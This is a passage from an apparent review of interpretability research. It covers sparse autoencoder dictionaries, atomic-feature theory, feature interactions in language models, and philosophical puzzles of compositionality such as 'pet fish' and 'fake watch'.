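Some parts of the space may have no gaps. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied words for months, years and places, which vary along a continuous scale instead of having yes-or-no attributes. How often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that this pattern places the months on a closed loop, and they find such a loop in both simple word vectors and a large language model. A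 point on the loop between April and May could reasonably represent the end of April. Historical years lie along an open curve.

One way to keep the features countable is to treat the whole loop as a single feature, the time of year, whose values are the points on the loop. A feature would then no longer be a direction, and April and May would be two values of one feature. But the similarity between April and May is the kind of relation that is supposed to give words their meanings, and it would lie within a single item in Grindrod's network instead of connecting two.

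## Choosing between decompositions

Even if features are countable, many different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations, and a researcher has to choose one. Peng and colleagues illustrate the choice with a person who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk from their window. This person could describe the view with one word, "sidewalktree", but would have to call a tree by itself a "nosidewalk sidewalktree".

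Let tree be the direction (1, 0) and sidewalk the direction (0, 1). The first dictionary contains these two directions. The second contains "sidewalktree", (1, 1), and "nosidewalk", (0, −1), as well as "notree", (−1, 0), for a sidewalk alone. It needs separate words for absences because strengths can't be negative, so nobody can subtract a word. In the second dictionary, a tree alone is

$$(1, 1) + (0, -1) = (1, 0)$$

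The number of words each dictionary needs depends on the view:

| View | Vector | First dictionary | Second dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and sidewalk | (1, 1) | 2 words | 1 word |
| Tree alone | (1, 0) | 1 word | 2 words |
| Sidewalk alone | (0, 1) | 1 word | 2 words |

If the view contains both a tree and a sidewalk on a fraction $p$ of days and only one of them on the rest, the first dictionary uses $1 + p$ words a day on average and the second uses $2 - p$. The second therefore uses fewer words if the tree and sidewalk appear together on more than half of all days. A third dictionary, with "tree", "sidewalk" and "sidewalktree", would describe each of these views in one word, but it is larger than the first.

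Training a sparse autoencoder involves a similar trade-off. The penalty on firing strengths favours short descriptions, and a large dictionary has room for compounds.

### Compounds in toy models

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration using artificial inputs that each combined one of two "colours" with one of two "shapes". A tiny network was trained to store these four features in two dimensions. It put the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on its activations mostly learned the diagonals, each of which represents one pairing of colour and shape.

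In the first experiment, the colour and shape in each input always had the same strength. Commenters pointed out, and Evan Anders agreed, that all the activations therefore lie on the diagonals, so the compounds are the natural features of the data. The compounds also incur a lower penalty, because if both strengths are $A$, the total firing strength is $2A$ with separate units but $\sqrt{2}A$ with one unit along the diagonal.

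The second experiment varied the two strengths independently, and the SAEs learned the compounds even more consistently. The penalty still slightly favours the diagonals. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average total activation is 1 with separate units and about 0.94 with diagonal ones. One commenter counted this as a success for the SAEs, because they had found four directions that describe the data and nothing in the data showed which axes the researchers intended.

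Anders and colleagues then let 75% of the inputs contain a single feature. More SAEs found the original four features, but many still did not. The same arithmetic now gives the original features the lower average penalty, about 0.63 compared with 0.77, so the remaining failures probably happened because training got stuck on a poor solution, not because of the objective.

### Splitting, absorption and "Einstein"

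SAEs trained on language models show related problems. In *feature splitting*, one unit in a small dictionary splits into several more specific units in a larger one. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a unit for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that split into units for letters, digits and encoded text. In *feature absorption*, a general unit stops firing in cases that a specific unit covers. A unit for words that start with "a" might not fire on words that start with "ab" because another unit fires on them.

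In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain the right units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units do not break down further).

Researchers tested completeness by moving units from larger dictionaries into smaller ones for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Some units made the reconstruction worse because the smaller dictionary already had their information, which was then counted twice. Others improved it, which showed that the smaller dictionary was missing information and not just grouping it more coarsely. For instance, a dictionary of 1,536 units had one for the phrase "make sure", while the dictionary of 768 units had nothing similar.

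Leask and colleagues tested whether SAE units are atomic by training a second SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 units. This "meta-SAE" rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 simpler ones. It split a unit for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right unit out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

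However, the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The components are also not parts of Einstein himself, since the capital E belongs to his name. The experiment shows something about the dictionary, namely that one direction is close to a sum of others that people can interpret.

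Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a canonical dictionary and recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and did not include the largest dictionaries.

Other methods produce different units. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) described activations with a few hundred features, each built from a small group of neurons. When they applied the method again to these features, specific ones such as JavaScript and Python merged into a general one for programming, the reverse of feature splitting. Their features were also better than SAE features at steering, so steering is not a reason to prefer SAE features.

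### Adding an adjective

An unstable dictionary might still give a reliable description if the units that fire on an input behave like a list of its properties. Calling a shovel yellow should then add units for yellow and keep the units for shovel. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this prediction.

They began with artificial activations made from known features. The smallest setting had up to 100 features, each active with a probability of 20%, in 50 dimensions. They trained SAEs on these activations and recorded which units fired for feature 1 alone, for feature 2 alone and for both together. Ideally, the units that fire for both together are exactly those that fire for at least one alone. The overlap with this ideal was typically between 0.8 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match. In a larger setting, with 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 features, the overlap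 was poor for very small dictionaries but high for sufficiently large ones, including some with fewer units than there were features.

The same test on real language models gave a different result. Bolik and colleagues took sentences such as "This is a shovel" and added up to five adjectives before the noun. Typically, 20–60% of the units that fired on the noun without adjectives no longer fired on it once adjectives were added. The losses grew with more adjectives and were often larger in later layers. The pattern was broadly similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

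The losses were similar in dictionaries designed to reduce absorption, which is evidence against the explanation that a unit for yellow shovels, for example, might replace one for shovels. Bolik and colleagues also think that interference between directions is too weak to explain the losses. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost units had been active earlier in the network. On the noun, most of these ended up close to zero instead of strongly negative. This suggests that the network had often represented the information and then stopped representing it there, rather than actively suppressing it.

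These results are good evidence against treating the active units as a list of the shovel's properties. They are weaker evidence about how the network represents shovels, because the test counts every unit that fires on the noun, whatever it responds to. A unit that responds to a noun directly after "a" would disappear from "a yellow shovel" even if nothing about the shovel had changed. In SAEs that allow only a fixed number of units to fire, any new unit has to replace an old one, but the losses also occurred in SAEs without this limit.

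The active units were no better than raw activations at matching human concepts either. Bolik and colleagues measured the similarity of two words by how many active units they shared. This measure was slightly worse at sorting words into categories, such as birds, than comparing the activations directly. It also had almost no relation to people's judgements of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

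### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues argue that there can be a single correct set of features, which they call atomic, even when dictionaries are unstable. Their theory assumes a version of the linear representation hypothesis in which at most $K$ of the $M$ features are active at once and no feature has a negative strength.

The directions must also satisfy a condition called *lower restricted isometry*. If $A$ is the matrix whose columns are the directions, then for some fixed number $\gamma$ greater than zero,

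$$\lVert Av \rVert \geq \gamma \lVert v \rVert$$

for every list of numbers $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. The limit is $2K$ because two descriptions of up to $K$ words each can differ in at most $2K$ words. If two different descriptions produced the same activation, their difference $v$ would not be zero but $Av$ would be, which the condition forbids. So each activation has only one description of $K$ words or fewer, and very different descriptions never give nearly the same activation.

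The five features on a pentagon break this condition for $K = 2$, because two of them together can give the same activation as a third alone. The toy networks with colours and shapes break it too, since they store opposite features that cancel out. The theory therefore doesn't predict that SAEs will find the original features in either case.

Another assumption, *richness*, concerns the inputs. For $K = 2$, each view that contains only tree and sidewalk can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the strengths of the two features. If the two strengths are always equal, all the points lie on one line and "sidewalktree" describes every view in one word. If tree is sometimes twice as strong as sidewalk, those points lie on a second line, and a second compound describes them. Richness requires that, for every pair of features, no finite number of such lines contains all the points, so any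 finite list of compounds leaves some views that need two words. For larger $K$, the same requirement applies to every set of $K$ features, with planes and higher-dimensional spaces as well as lines.

Given these assumptions, Peng and colleagues prove that the atomic dictionary is the only efficient one. Any other dictionary that satisfies the isometry condition and describes every activation exactly has these limitations:

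- It can't have a shorter maximum description than $K$ words.
- If it contains fewer than $M$ words, it needs at least $2K$ words for some inputs.
- If it has the same size and the same maximum description length, it is the atomic dictionary with its words in a different order.

For example, if 30 words are enough for any text, removing even one word from the dictionary and redesigning the rest would leave some text that needs at least 60.

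Adding a bench shows why the features are unique. Suppose each view contains at most two of tree, sidewalk and bench. The views with a tree and a sidewalk fill one plane, and the views with a tree and a bench fill another. The planes meet in a line, which is the direction for tree. Another dictionary of three words that also uses at most two per view needs a pair of words for each plane. With only three words, the two pairs must share one, and that word must lie on the line where the planes meet. If trees never appeared with benches, the second plane would be missing, and the tree direction could tilt towards or away from the sidewalk direction.

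The theorem assumes, rather than shows, that networks have atomic features. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may find the conclusion so strong that it counts against the postulate. Richness is also an idealization. No finite collection of texts satisfies it, because finitely many lines can cover the texts' points. It also fails when one feature can't occur without another, as when every text about jazz is also about music.

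### What smaller dictionaries recover

Nobody knows how many features a network has, so any dictionary that researchers train is likely to be too small. According to the *recovery principle*, a dictionary that is too small still contains some of the atomic features, starting with the most common. Let $p_i$ be the fraction of inputs in which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these fractions for all features outside the $m$ most common. A dictionary of $m$ units recovers feature $i$ if

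$$p_i \geq C \, T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$. The dictionary must use the right $K$, and its reconstruction error must be within a fixed factor of the lowest possible. The inputs must vary too. Each feature has to appear reasonably often without any given other one, because no dictionary can separate two features that always occur together. The strengths of the features must also be well spread out.

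The guarantee is rather weak. Suppose the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^2$. The number of features guaranteed to be recovered then grows as the square root of the dictionary size. For 4,096 units, this is 64 times an unknown constant. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share of the features than the guarantee covers.

They also prove a version for features that form hierarchies, such as pet, dog and cat. It guarantees units that fire on the right inputs but not units with the exact original directions. Their explanation of feature splitting starts from the number of units available to the three features:

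1. With one unit, the best direction is mostly pet, with a little dog and cat mixed in, and it fires on every pet.
2. With two units, one combines pet with dog and the other combines pet with cat, so neither fires on every pet.
3. With three units, pet, dog and cat can each have their own.

A general feature should therefore disappear as dictionaries grow and then return in still larger ones. Peng and colleagues found an example in the unit for the prefix "a". The table shows how often this unit fired on inputs with four longer prefixes:

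| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary of 2,048 units, separate units for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those inputs instead. But the dictionaries also differed in how many units could fire at once, with a limit of 32 in the two smaller ones and 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit for the smaller dictionaries, the dip disappeared. Too strict a limit on active units may therefore contribute more to splitting than a small dictionary does.

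On this account, the "Einstein" unit could be a compound that appeared because the penalty on active units was too high. A dictionary with a suitable penalty would have separate units for scientists and for Germany, and perhaps another for Einstein. Peng and colleagues similarly suggest that units with similar directions for places in San Francisco may all contain a shared feature for the area.

### Tests on embedding models

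Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These models turn a whole text into a single vector, which a search engine, for example, can compare with the vectors of other texts. The researchers trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 units on about 90 million of these vectors. They counted two directions as matching if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, where 1 means they point the same way.

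If dictionaries recover the most common features first, many units in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. Peng and colleagues compared the directions of units in 4,096-unit dictionaries with those in five larger sizes, and found that 72.6% for the Gemini model and 69.4% for the Nemotron model had a match in all five. When they matched units by when they fired instead of by direction, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

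Dictionaries trained on different texts should also share the features that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of dictionary directions matched across training sets. One training set contained only datasets built from Wikipedia, and another contained none of those datasets. Similar texts might produce some matches whatever the method, so the researchers made the same comparison using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of PCA directions matched, and the median was 1%.

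Finally, large dictionaries should recover both general and specific features. In tests with known hierarchies of prefixes, places and species, recovery at every level was best in one of the two largest sizes. The largest Gemini dictionary also contained chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns.

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that features simply become more specific as dictionaries grow, but they leave three doubts. One is that embedding models produce a single vector for a whole text, whereas the Dallas and "Einstein" results concern activations inside models that predict the next word. Peng and colleagues suggest studying such activations next.

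The features that persist are also only a small share of the largest dictionary. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900, or roughly 2% of 131,072. The test therefore provides little evidence about rare, specific features, the kind for which the "Einstein" result raises the question of compounds. Between the two models' largest dictionaries, only about 11,000 units, or 8% of each, had closely matching firing patterns.

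The most relevant objection to the theory is that compounds could be stable too. If trees appeared beside sidewalks in every training set, dictionaries of every size might contain "sidewalktree". The high matching rates suggest that SAEs respond to something consistent in the models but don't show that it is atomic.

### What the theorem assumes about the world

The uniqueness theorem requires some views in which the tree appears without the sidewalk, and others in which both appear in varying proportions. It therefore assumes something about which combinations occur across inputs, but not that a tree, a sidewalk or anything else has parts.

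The example can obscure this, because a view of a tree beside a sidewalk does have the tree and the sidewalk as parts. Suppose instead that a network represents how blue and how square things are, and that these vary independently. The same reasoning would favour separate features for blueness and squareness, but neither is a part of a blue square, whose parts are its corners, sides and smaller regions.

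A referent can also have parts that don't get separate features. A tree has a trunk and a crown, but someone who sees only whole trees, with both parts always equally prominent, can describe every view with one feature for the pair. If a storm then leaves some bare trunks standing, the observer has a reason to use separate features for trunk and crown, even though the surviving trees have the same parts as before.

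When different observers agree on features, their agreement probably reflects which things occur together in the world, but it does not show how the world itself is divided. Peng and colleagues note that nearly all languages have words for certain concepts, such as river, knee, red and five, and suggest that the pressure to describe things briefly might explain this. The agreement on "river" probably reflects the fact that rivers occur in many different surroundings. But a shared concept need not correspond to a part of what it describes. Five dots have no part that is the number five, and the example works just as well if numbers have no parts at all.

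Researchers can also choose the features in advance. El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, started from a fixed list of visual concepts, such as blond hair, blue eyes and being on horseback. They learned a representation for each from about 1,500 prompts for an image generator, leaving out some combinations. Replacing dark hair with blond worked in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, including scenes where the training prompts had never combined blond hair with blue eyes, though other details sometimes changed. So concepts chosen in advance can also recombine successfully, at least in the easy case of hair colour. "On horseback" is a single entry on their list, although a picture of someone on horseback contains both a rider and a horse.

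## Pet fish, fake watches and feature interactions

Blond hair and blue eyes recombine easily because a picture can show both without either changing the other. In language, one word often changes what another means, so an interpretability researcher who finds a *fake* feature and a *watch* feature active together could wrongly conclude that the text describes a watch.

"Brown cow" is as simple as hair and eyes. It applies to whatever belongs to both the set of brown things and the set of cows, so the rule is to take the overlap:

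$$m(\text{brown cow}) = m(\text{brown}) \cap m(\text{cow})$$

Linguists call such a phrase *intersective*. Like the rules for numerals, this one satisfies functional determination without Building.

"Small elephant" needs a different rule. A small elephant is an elephant, and therefore an animal, but it isn't a small animal. Intersecting the set the noun names with one fixed set of small things won't work for every phrase, so the rule has to take its standard of size from the noun.

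### Pet fish

A pet fish is anything that is both a pet and a fish, so this phrase is intersective too, but it is a problem for prototype theory, which psychologists proposed as an alternative to definitions. According to this theory, the concept of a bird represents features that are typical of birds, such as flying, even though some birds lack them. A typical pet is furry and a typical fish lives in the sea. But a typical pet fish, as Hampton (2017) notes, is something like a goldfish or a guppy, which is not typical of either pets or fish.

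In *The red Herring and the pet fish* (1996), Fodor and Lepore defend an argument against prototype theory:

1. People can form indefinitely many complex concepts, so concepts must be compositional.
2. Prototypes are not compositional. Someone might know the prototypes of pets and of fish and still be unable to work out the prototype of a pet fish.
3. So concepts are not prototypes.

"Pet fish" seems to be an ordinary case in which prototypes fail to combine. Other researchers had suggested that this happens only in relatively exotic cases, which would be difficult for any theory.

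A better reply is that a prototype may contain more than the most typical example. Suppose it also records how common each kind of animal is among pets or among fish, with these invented figures:

| Animal | Share of pets | Share of fish | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Goldfish | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Cod | 0 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Tuna | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |

Goldfish are rare in both columns, but they are the only animals that appear in both, so multiplying the columns makes them the typical pet fish. Multiplication is a rule for combining the whole distributions, even though no rule combines just their most typical examples.

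This answers the original example, but two difficulties remain. Living in a tank is arguably typical of pet fish but not of pets or fish in general, so it must come from what people know about goldfish. A defender can accept this and say that people first combine the prototypes and then add what they know about the result. "Pet whale" is harder to explain. Everyone understands the phrase, but no animal has a share above zero among both pets and whales, so every product is zero and the rule returns no prototype.

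The argument is also limited to stereotypes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the compositionality of stereotypes and the compositionality of truth conditions as separate claims, so a language might satisfy one and not the other. Even if nobody can work out the typical pet fish from the typical pet and the typical fish, the words "pet" and "fish" still determine which animals are pet fish.

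### Golden mountains

People understand "golden mountain", as they do "pet whale", although nothing fits either phrase. Golden things and mountains both exist, so each word has something to refer to, but no golden thing is a mountain. This is the reverse of Schiffer's proposal that a whole sentence has content although its parts need no referents.

The overlap rule still works for "golden mountain", since the empty set is a valid result. However, it gives the same result for "flying pig", and the two phrases differ in content. One remedy is to apply the rule to possible situations as well as the actual one. Some possible situations contain golden mountains but no flying pigs, so the phrases pick out different sets there. The content of "golden mountain" is then a function that returns the overlap for each situation, and the contents of "golden" and "mountain" still determine that function.

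Alexius Meinong held that the golden mountain is an object that is both golden and a mountain, although it doesn't exist. Russell avoided such objects by analysing "The golden mountain does not exist" as a denial that exactly one thing is both golden and a mountain. On his analysis, the sentence is meaningful and true even though there is no referent whose parts could match the words. Similarly, if a language model activates a *golden* feature and a *mountain* feature while it processes a fairy tale, the combination may well have content, but it gives no reason to think that a golden mountain exists.

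### Fake watches

A fake watch isn't a watch, at least in the strict sense of the word, so the overlap rule fails. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) describes this as a challenge that "privative" adjectives such as "fake" pose for compositional theories. The challenge is to find the right rule. A rough one is that "fake" takes a noun's content and returns things someone has made to pass for what the noun describes.

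This rule depends on what the noun means, not just on which things it applies to. If all the doctors in a village golf and no one else there does, "doctor" and "golfer" apply to the same villagers, but a fake doctor and a fake golfer pretend to do different things.

Partee proposed instead that listeners widen the noun's meaning. "Is that watch real or fake?" makes sense only if "watch" can cover fakes, and within this wider set, "fake" selects some members as an ordinary adjective would. A third possibility is that people rely on analogy. Someone who knows that a fake watch isn't a watch might infer that a fake clock isn't a clock without applying any rule for "fake". The 2025 paper models such judgements about membership, but it doesn't claim that people can work out the whole meaning of a phrase by analogy.

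On the first proposal, the content of "watch" helps determine the content of "fake watch" even though it isn't true of the object. So a *watch* feature's activation on "fake watch" isn't necessarily an error, and it doesn't show that the model represents the object as a watch.

Noun compounds threaten compositionality more directly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "dog spoon" at a child's birthday party. If each spoon has a picture of a different animal, the dog spoon is the one with the dog. If the spoons are plain and the dogs at the party have slobbered on one, the dog spoon is that one. The words and grammar are the same in both cases, so they don't seem to fix the meaning by themselves.

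One reply is that the phrase always means a spoon somehow related to dogs. But if "Heather's horse" meant any horse somehow related to Heather, "Heather's horse won" would be true after every horse race, since every horse is related to her in some way. Another reply is that the phrase contains an unspoken element for the relation, and context supplies its value. Whether English has such elements is an empirical question. "Fake watch" raises no comparable problem, because a rule can still determine its meaning, even if the rule is complicated.

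### Adjectives and nouns in language models

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared models' answers about adjective-noun phrases with what a classifier can read from the models' activations. They tested 12 models from four families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters. One set of questions tested whether adding an adjective preserves an inference. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "The alleged thief was arrested" doesn't imply that a thief was arrested. Another set tested whether an adjective carries over to a broader category, as it does from "red car" to "red vehicle" but not from "small elephant" to "small animal".

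The models' scores varied widely. On the first set, Llama 2 7B scored 78 out of 100, while a version of it trained to follow instructions scored 18. On the second set, five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33, the score a model would get by giving the same answer to every question in a balanced set. The scores may therefore depend more on how a model responds to the format than on what it represents about elephants.

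The classifiers did better than chance in every model and usually did best in the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models consistently encode compositional information but don't consistently express it. They acknowledge that the classifiers don't show whether the models use this information. A classifier might also succeed by detecting the adjective alone, since "alleged" blocks the inference with almost any noun. Success on adjectives whose effect depends on the noun would be better evidence that the models combine the adjective with the noun.

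Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, tested rules for combining the embeddings of two words to predict the embedding of their compound. They used 8,956 compounds, such as "bookstore" and "hamstring". In three recent embedding models, adding the two vectors gave an average cosine similarity of 0.772 to the real embedding. The best method, a linear formula fitted to the data, reached 0.868. Multiplying the vectors entry by entry gave similarities near zero.

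A high cosine similarity can be misleading. Addition scored 0.891 in the older model BERT, higher than in any of the recent models, but BERT also gives unrelated compounds similar vectors. The recent models separated predicted compounds from random pairs much more clearly.

The success of addition doesn't show that compounds are intersective; a hamstring, for example, isn't a string that is also ham. Plain addition also predicts the same vector for "houseboat" and "boathouse", because the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. In one of the recent models, addition worked as well for invented words such as "zoodough" as for real compounds. Nagar and colleagues take this to suggest that compositionality comes from the architecture rather than the training data. But real and invented compounds both share their spelling with their parts, so some of the similarity may come from the letters.

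### Multiplying feature strengths

A standard SAE also combines features by adding them. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) argues that addition can't distinguish a compound from the mere co-occurrence of its parts. In its example, an SAE must represent "Starbucks" either with a dedicated unit or with units for *star* and *coffee*, which might both be active for other reasons.

PolySAE keeps the standard encoder, which decides how strongly each unit fires, but adds products of these strengths to the reconstruction:

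$$\hat{f} = a_0 + \sum_i z_i a_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} z_i z_j b_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} z_i z_j z_k c_{ijk}$$

Here $\hat{f}$ is the rebuilt activation, $a_0$ is a constant vector, and $z_i$ is the strength of unit $i$. The first sum is the ordinary SAE. In the second, each pair of units has its own direction $b_{ij}$, and the third does the same for triples. The learned numbers $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ scale these extra terms. If *coffee* has strength 2 and *star* has strength 3, their product multiplies the pair's direction by 6. If either strength is zero, the pair contributes nothing.

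The dictionaries had 16,384 units, which form more than 134 million pairs, so learning a separate direction for each would be impractical. PolySAE instead condenses the strengths into a short list of weighted sums, for example 64 of them, and squares each sum. Squaring produces the products:

$$(uz_1 + vz_2)^2 = u^2z_1^2 + 2uvz_1z_2 + v^2z_2^2$$

Each squared sum has one learned direction, so all the pairs share 64 directions in different mixtures. On GPT-2 Small this adds about 3% to the number of parameters.

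Some of the strongest interactions look like meaningful combinations. Units for surgery and for transgender topics interact at "gender reassignment surgery", and units for genetics and for "mod" interact at "genetically-modified trees". Koromilas and colleagues asked a language model to rate 70,000 of the stronger pairs for how well the interaction matched the compound concept its two units suggested. About 12% of the pairs scored above 0.9 out of 1, which gives 8,550 plausible compounds.

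They also checked whether the interaction terms only record which units often fire together. The correlation between interaction strength and co-firing frequency was 0.06, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of units in an ordinary SAE. The comparison is somewhat unfair because covariance is a measure of how units fire together. The low correlation shows that PolySAE learned something other than co-firing frequency, but it doesn't show that PolySAE learned meanings.

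"Starbucks" is a poor example of composition. Nobody could work out from "star" and "coffee" that the word names a particular company, and its "star" comes from the surname Starbuck. The product term also doesn't fully separate compounds from co-occurrence. If both units fired on the same word in a sentence about a film star drinking coffee, their product would be above zero too.

PolySAE's measured gains are mostly for single units. Koromilas and colleagues tested how well the best single unit could classify texts, for example by programming language or by the profession of the person in a biography. Across four language models and three SAE designs, PolySAE raised the average F1 score (out of 100) by about 8 points. With the design that keeps a fixed number of the strongest units, the score rose from 67.1 to 77.9 on GPT-2 Small but only from 67.7 to 68.4 on Gemma-2-2B. When the classifier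 could use five units, PolySAE's advantage on GPT-2 Small shrank from 10.8 points to 2.4, and the ordinary SAE did better on Gemma.

These classifiers use only the units' strengths, not the product terms. The gains are therefore evidence that training with products changes what the units learn, perhaps by leaving them less context to represent, but not that the network combines features by multiplication. If it did, the products should have reduced the reconstruction error, but the error fell in only three of the 12 comparisons and rose slightly in most of the others. An ordinary dictionary with dedicated units for compounds can apparently describe the activations about as well, so it remains unclear which dictionary is right.

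In the steering experiment, Koromilas and colleagues took 27 compound concepts and added the directions of each concept's two component units to GPT-2's activations, without the interaction term. The intended word moved up the model's ranking of likely next words in 230 of 324 cases and down in only three. Adding the directions for Canada and oil, for instance, led the model to complete a sentence about a pipeline with "Keystone XL". PolySAE's directions worked better than those of an ordinary SAE for 21 of the 27 concepts. Since the intervention only added the directions, any further combining must have happened in GPT-2's later layers.

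### Removing features in combination

The later layers of a network are not linear, so the effects of two features on its output need not add up even if the SAE adds their directions. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how close these effects come to adding up. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active SAE features at one layer and position. They removed the contributions of some of these features, left the rest of the activation unchanged, and ran the remaining layers. They recorded a single number from the output, such as how much higher the model scored the correct form of a verb than the incorrect one. Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, so they sampled 384, using 256 to fit a formula and the other 128 to test it.

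Their *additivity residual* is the fraction of the variation in this number that no sum of separate effects can explain. Suppose that there are only two features, and that the response is 0 without them, 1 with either alone, and 4 with both:

| Features kept | Response | Best additive prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| First only | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Second only | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
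| Both | 4 | 3.5 | 0.25 |

The mean response is 1.5. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is

$$\frac{2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 6.25}{4} = 2.25$$

The best additive formula starts at −0.5 and adds 2 for each feature kept. It is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the interaction accounts for 0.25 of the total variance of 2.25, and the residual is about 0.11.

In this example, the two features together have twice the effect that their separate effects would suggest, yet the residual is only 0.11. If the response were 1 with both features and 0 otherwise, so that neither feature did anything alone, the residual would still be only one third. A low residual therefore means that a sum predicts most of the variation across subsets, but particular features can still interact strongly.

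Ma and colleagues tested three models on six behaviours, including copying names, recalling facts and comparing numbers. The median residual in these 18 settings ranged from 0.015 to 0.082, so separate effects typically explained more than 90% of the variation. Residuals were often higher in earlier layers, reaching 0.32 when Llama-3.1 8B compared numbers, probably partly because an earlier change passes through more of the network before it affects the output.

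Low residuals might only show that the later layers respond almost linearly to any change of this kind. To check this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 16 features' contributions with 16 new pieces, using a rotation within the space the contributions span that kept their total the same. They then removed subsets of the new pieces.

The SAE features had lower median residuals than the rotated pieces in all 18 settings. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the medians were 0.0218 for the SAE features and 0.1196 for the rotated pieces. Some differences were tiny. When the same model compared numbers, the medians were 0.0646 and 0.0656, and the SAE features did better than the typical rotation on only 54% of prompts. The control is good evidence that SAE features are more convenient units for predicting behaviour than arbitrary pieces of the same activation. It doesn't show that they are the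 best units, because random rotations are a weak baseline.

Adding a term for every pair of features improved the predictions further. Ma and colleagues measured this by *rank fidelity*, the correlation between the predicted and actual order of the subsets, where 1 means the same order. Average rank fidelity rose from 0.978 to 0.996. A formula with the same number of randomly chosen three-way terms did worse than the formula with pairs in every setting, so the improvement didn't come just from having more terms.

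Interactions mattered much more in steering. Ma and colleagues took 16 directions that other researchers had published for improving Llama-3.1 8B's answers to multiple-choice questions, and tested 1,024 combinations of them on 1,400 questions from 14 subjects. Predictions based on each direction's separate effect ordered the combinations with a rank fidelity of only 0.5874. Adding pairwise terms raised this to 0.7790 and reduced the residual from 0.64 to 0.39.

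Each steering direction acts at a different layer, so the later ones act on activations that the earlier ones have already changed. Scoring answers only as right or wrong may also contribute to the interactions, because a small push then matters only if it changes the model's choice. Researchers who have tested directions one at a time therefore can't assume that their effects will add up. Testing them in pairs helps only in some subjects. Pairwise terms raised rank fidelity by 0.40 in chemistry but lowered it in four subjects, including law and mathematics.

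### From effects to meanings

None of these behaviours depends on how an adjective modifies a noun, but one could run the same experiment on phrases. Suppose that a *fake* feature raises the score of the next word "replica" by 3, a *watch* feature raises it by 1, and together they raise it by 4. The effects are additive and the residual is zero, but a fake watch isn't a watch, so additive effects on one output don't establish that the phrase is intersective.

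Even intersective content can produce an interaction. If a model answers "yes" to "Is this a brown cow?" only when its *brown* and *cow* features are both active, neither feature alone affects the answer. The residual in this case is one third, although "brown cow" is the simplest kind of combination.

Interactions don't refute compositionality either, because a compositional rule need not be additive. "Three dozen" names 36 and "three score" names 60. Replacing "three" with "five" adds 24 to the first number and 40 to the second, so the effect of one word depends on the other. But the rule is multiplication in both cases, and anyone who knows the words can apply it.

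Evidence against compositionality would need a case more like "dog spoon", where the same parts in the same arrangement seem to produce different contents. Removing subsets of features can't provide such a case, because each removal changes which parts are present. A researcher could put "dog spoon" into two stories, one with pictures on the spoons and one with slobbering dogs, and compare the activations at the phrase. If a feature for pictures appeared in one and a feature for slobber in the other, the model might be filling in the unstated relation, and the combination could still be compositional.

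## John loves Mary: representing who did what

"John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same three words, and only the arrangement tells a reader who loves whom. A sum of vectors has no arrangement. If John is (1, 2) and Mary is (2, 1), then

$$(1, 2) + (2, 1) = (3, 3) = (2, 1) + (1, 2)$$

Adding a vector for *loves* changes both totals by the same amount, so they stay equal. More dimensions don't help, because the order of the terms never affects a sum. A researcher who finds features for John, Mary and love active together can't tell which of the two sentences the model was given. The input might even have been "John and Mary love opera". Something else has to mark who does the loving, which researchers call *binding*.

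### Features with roles built in

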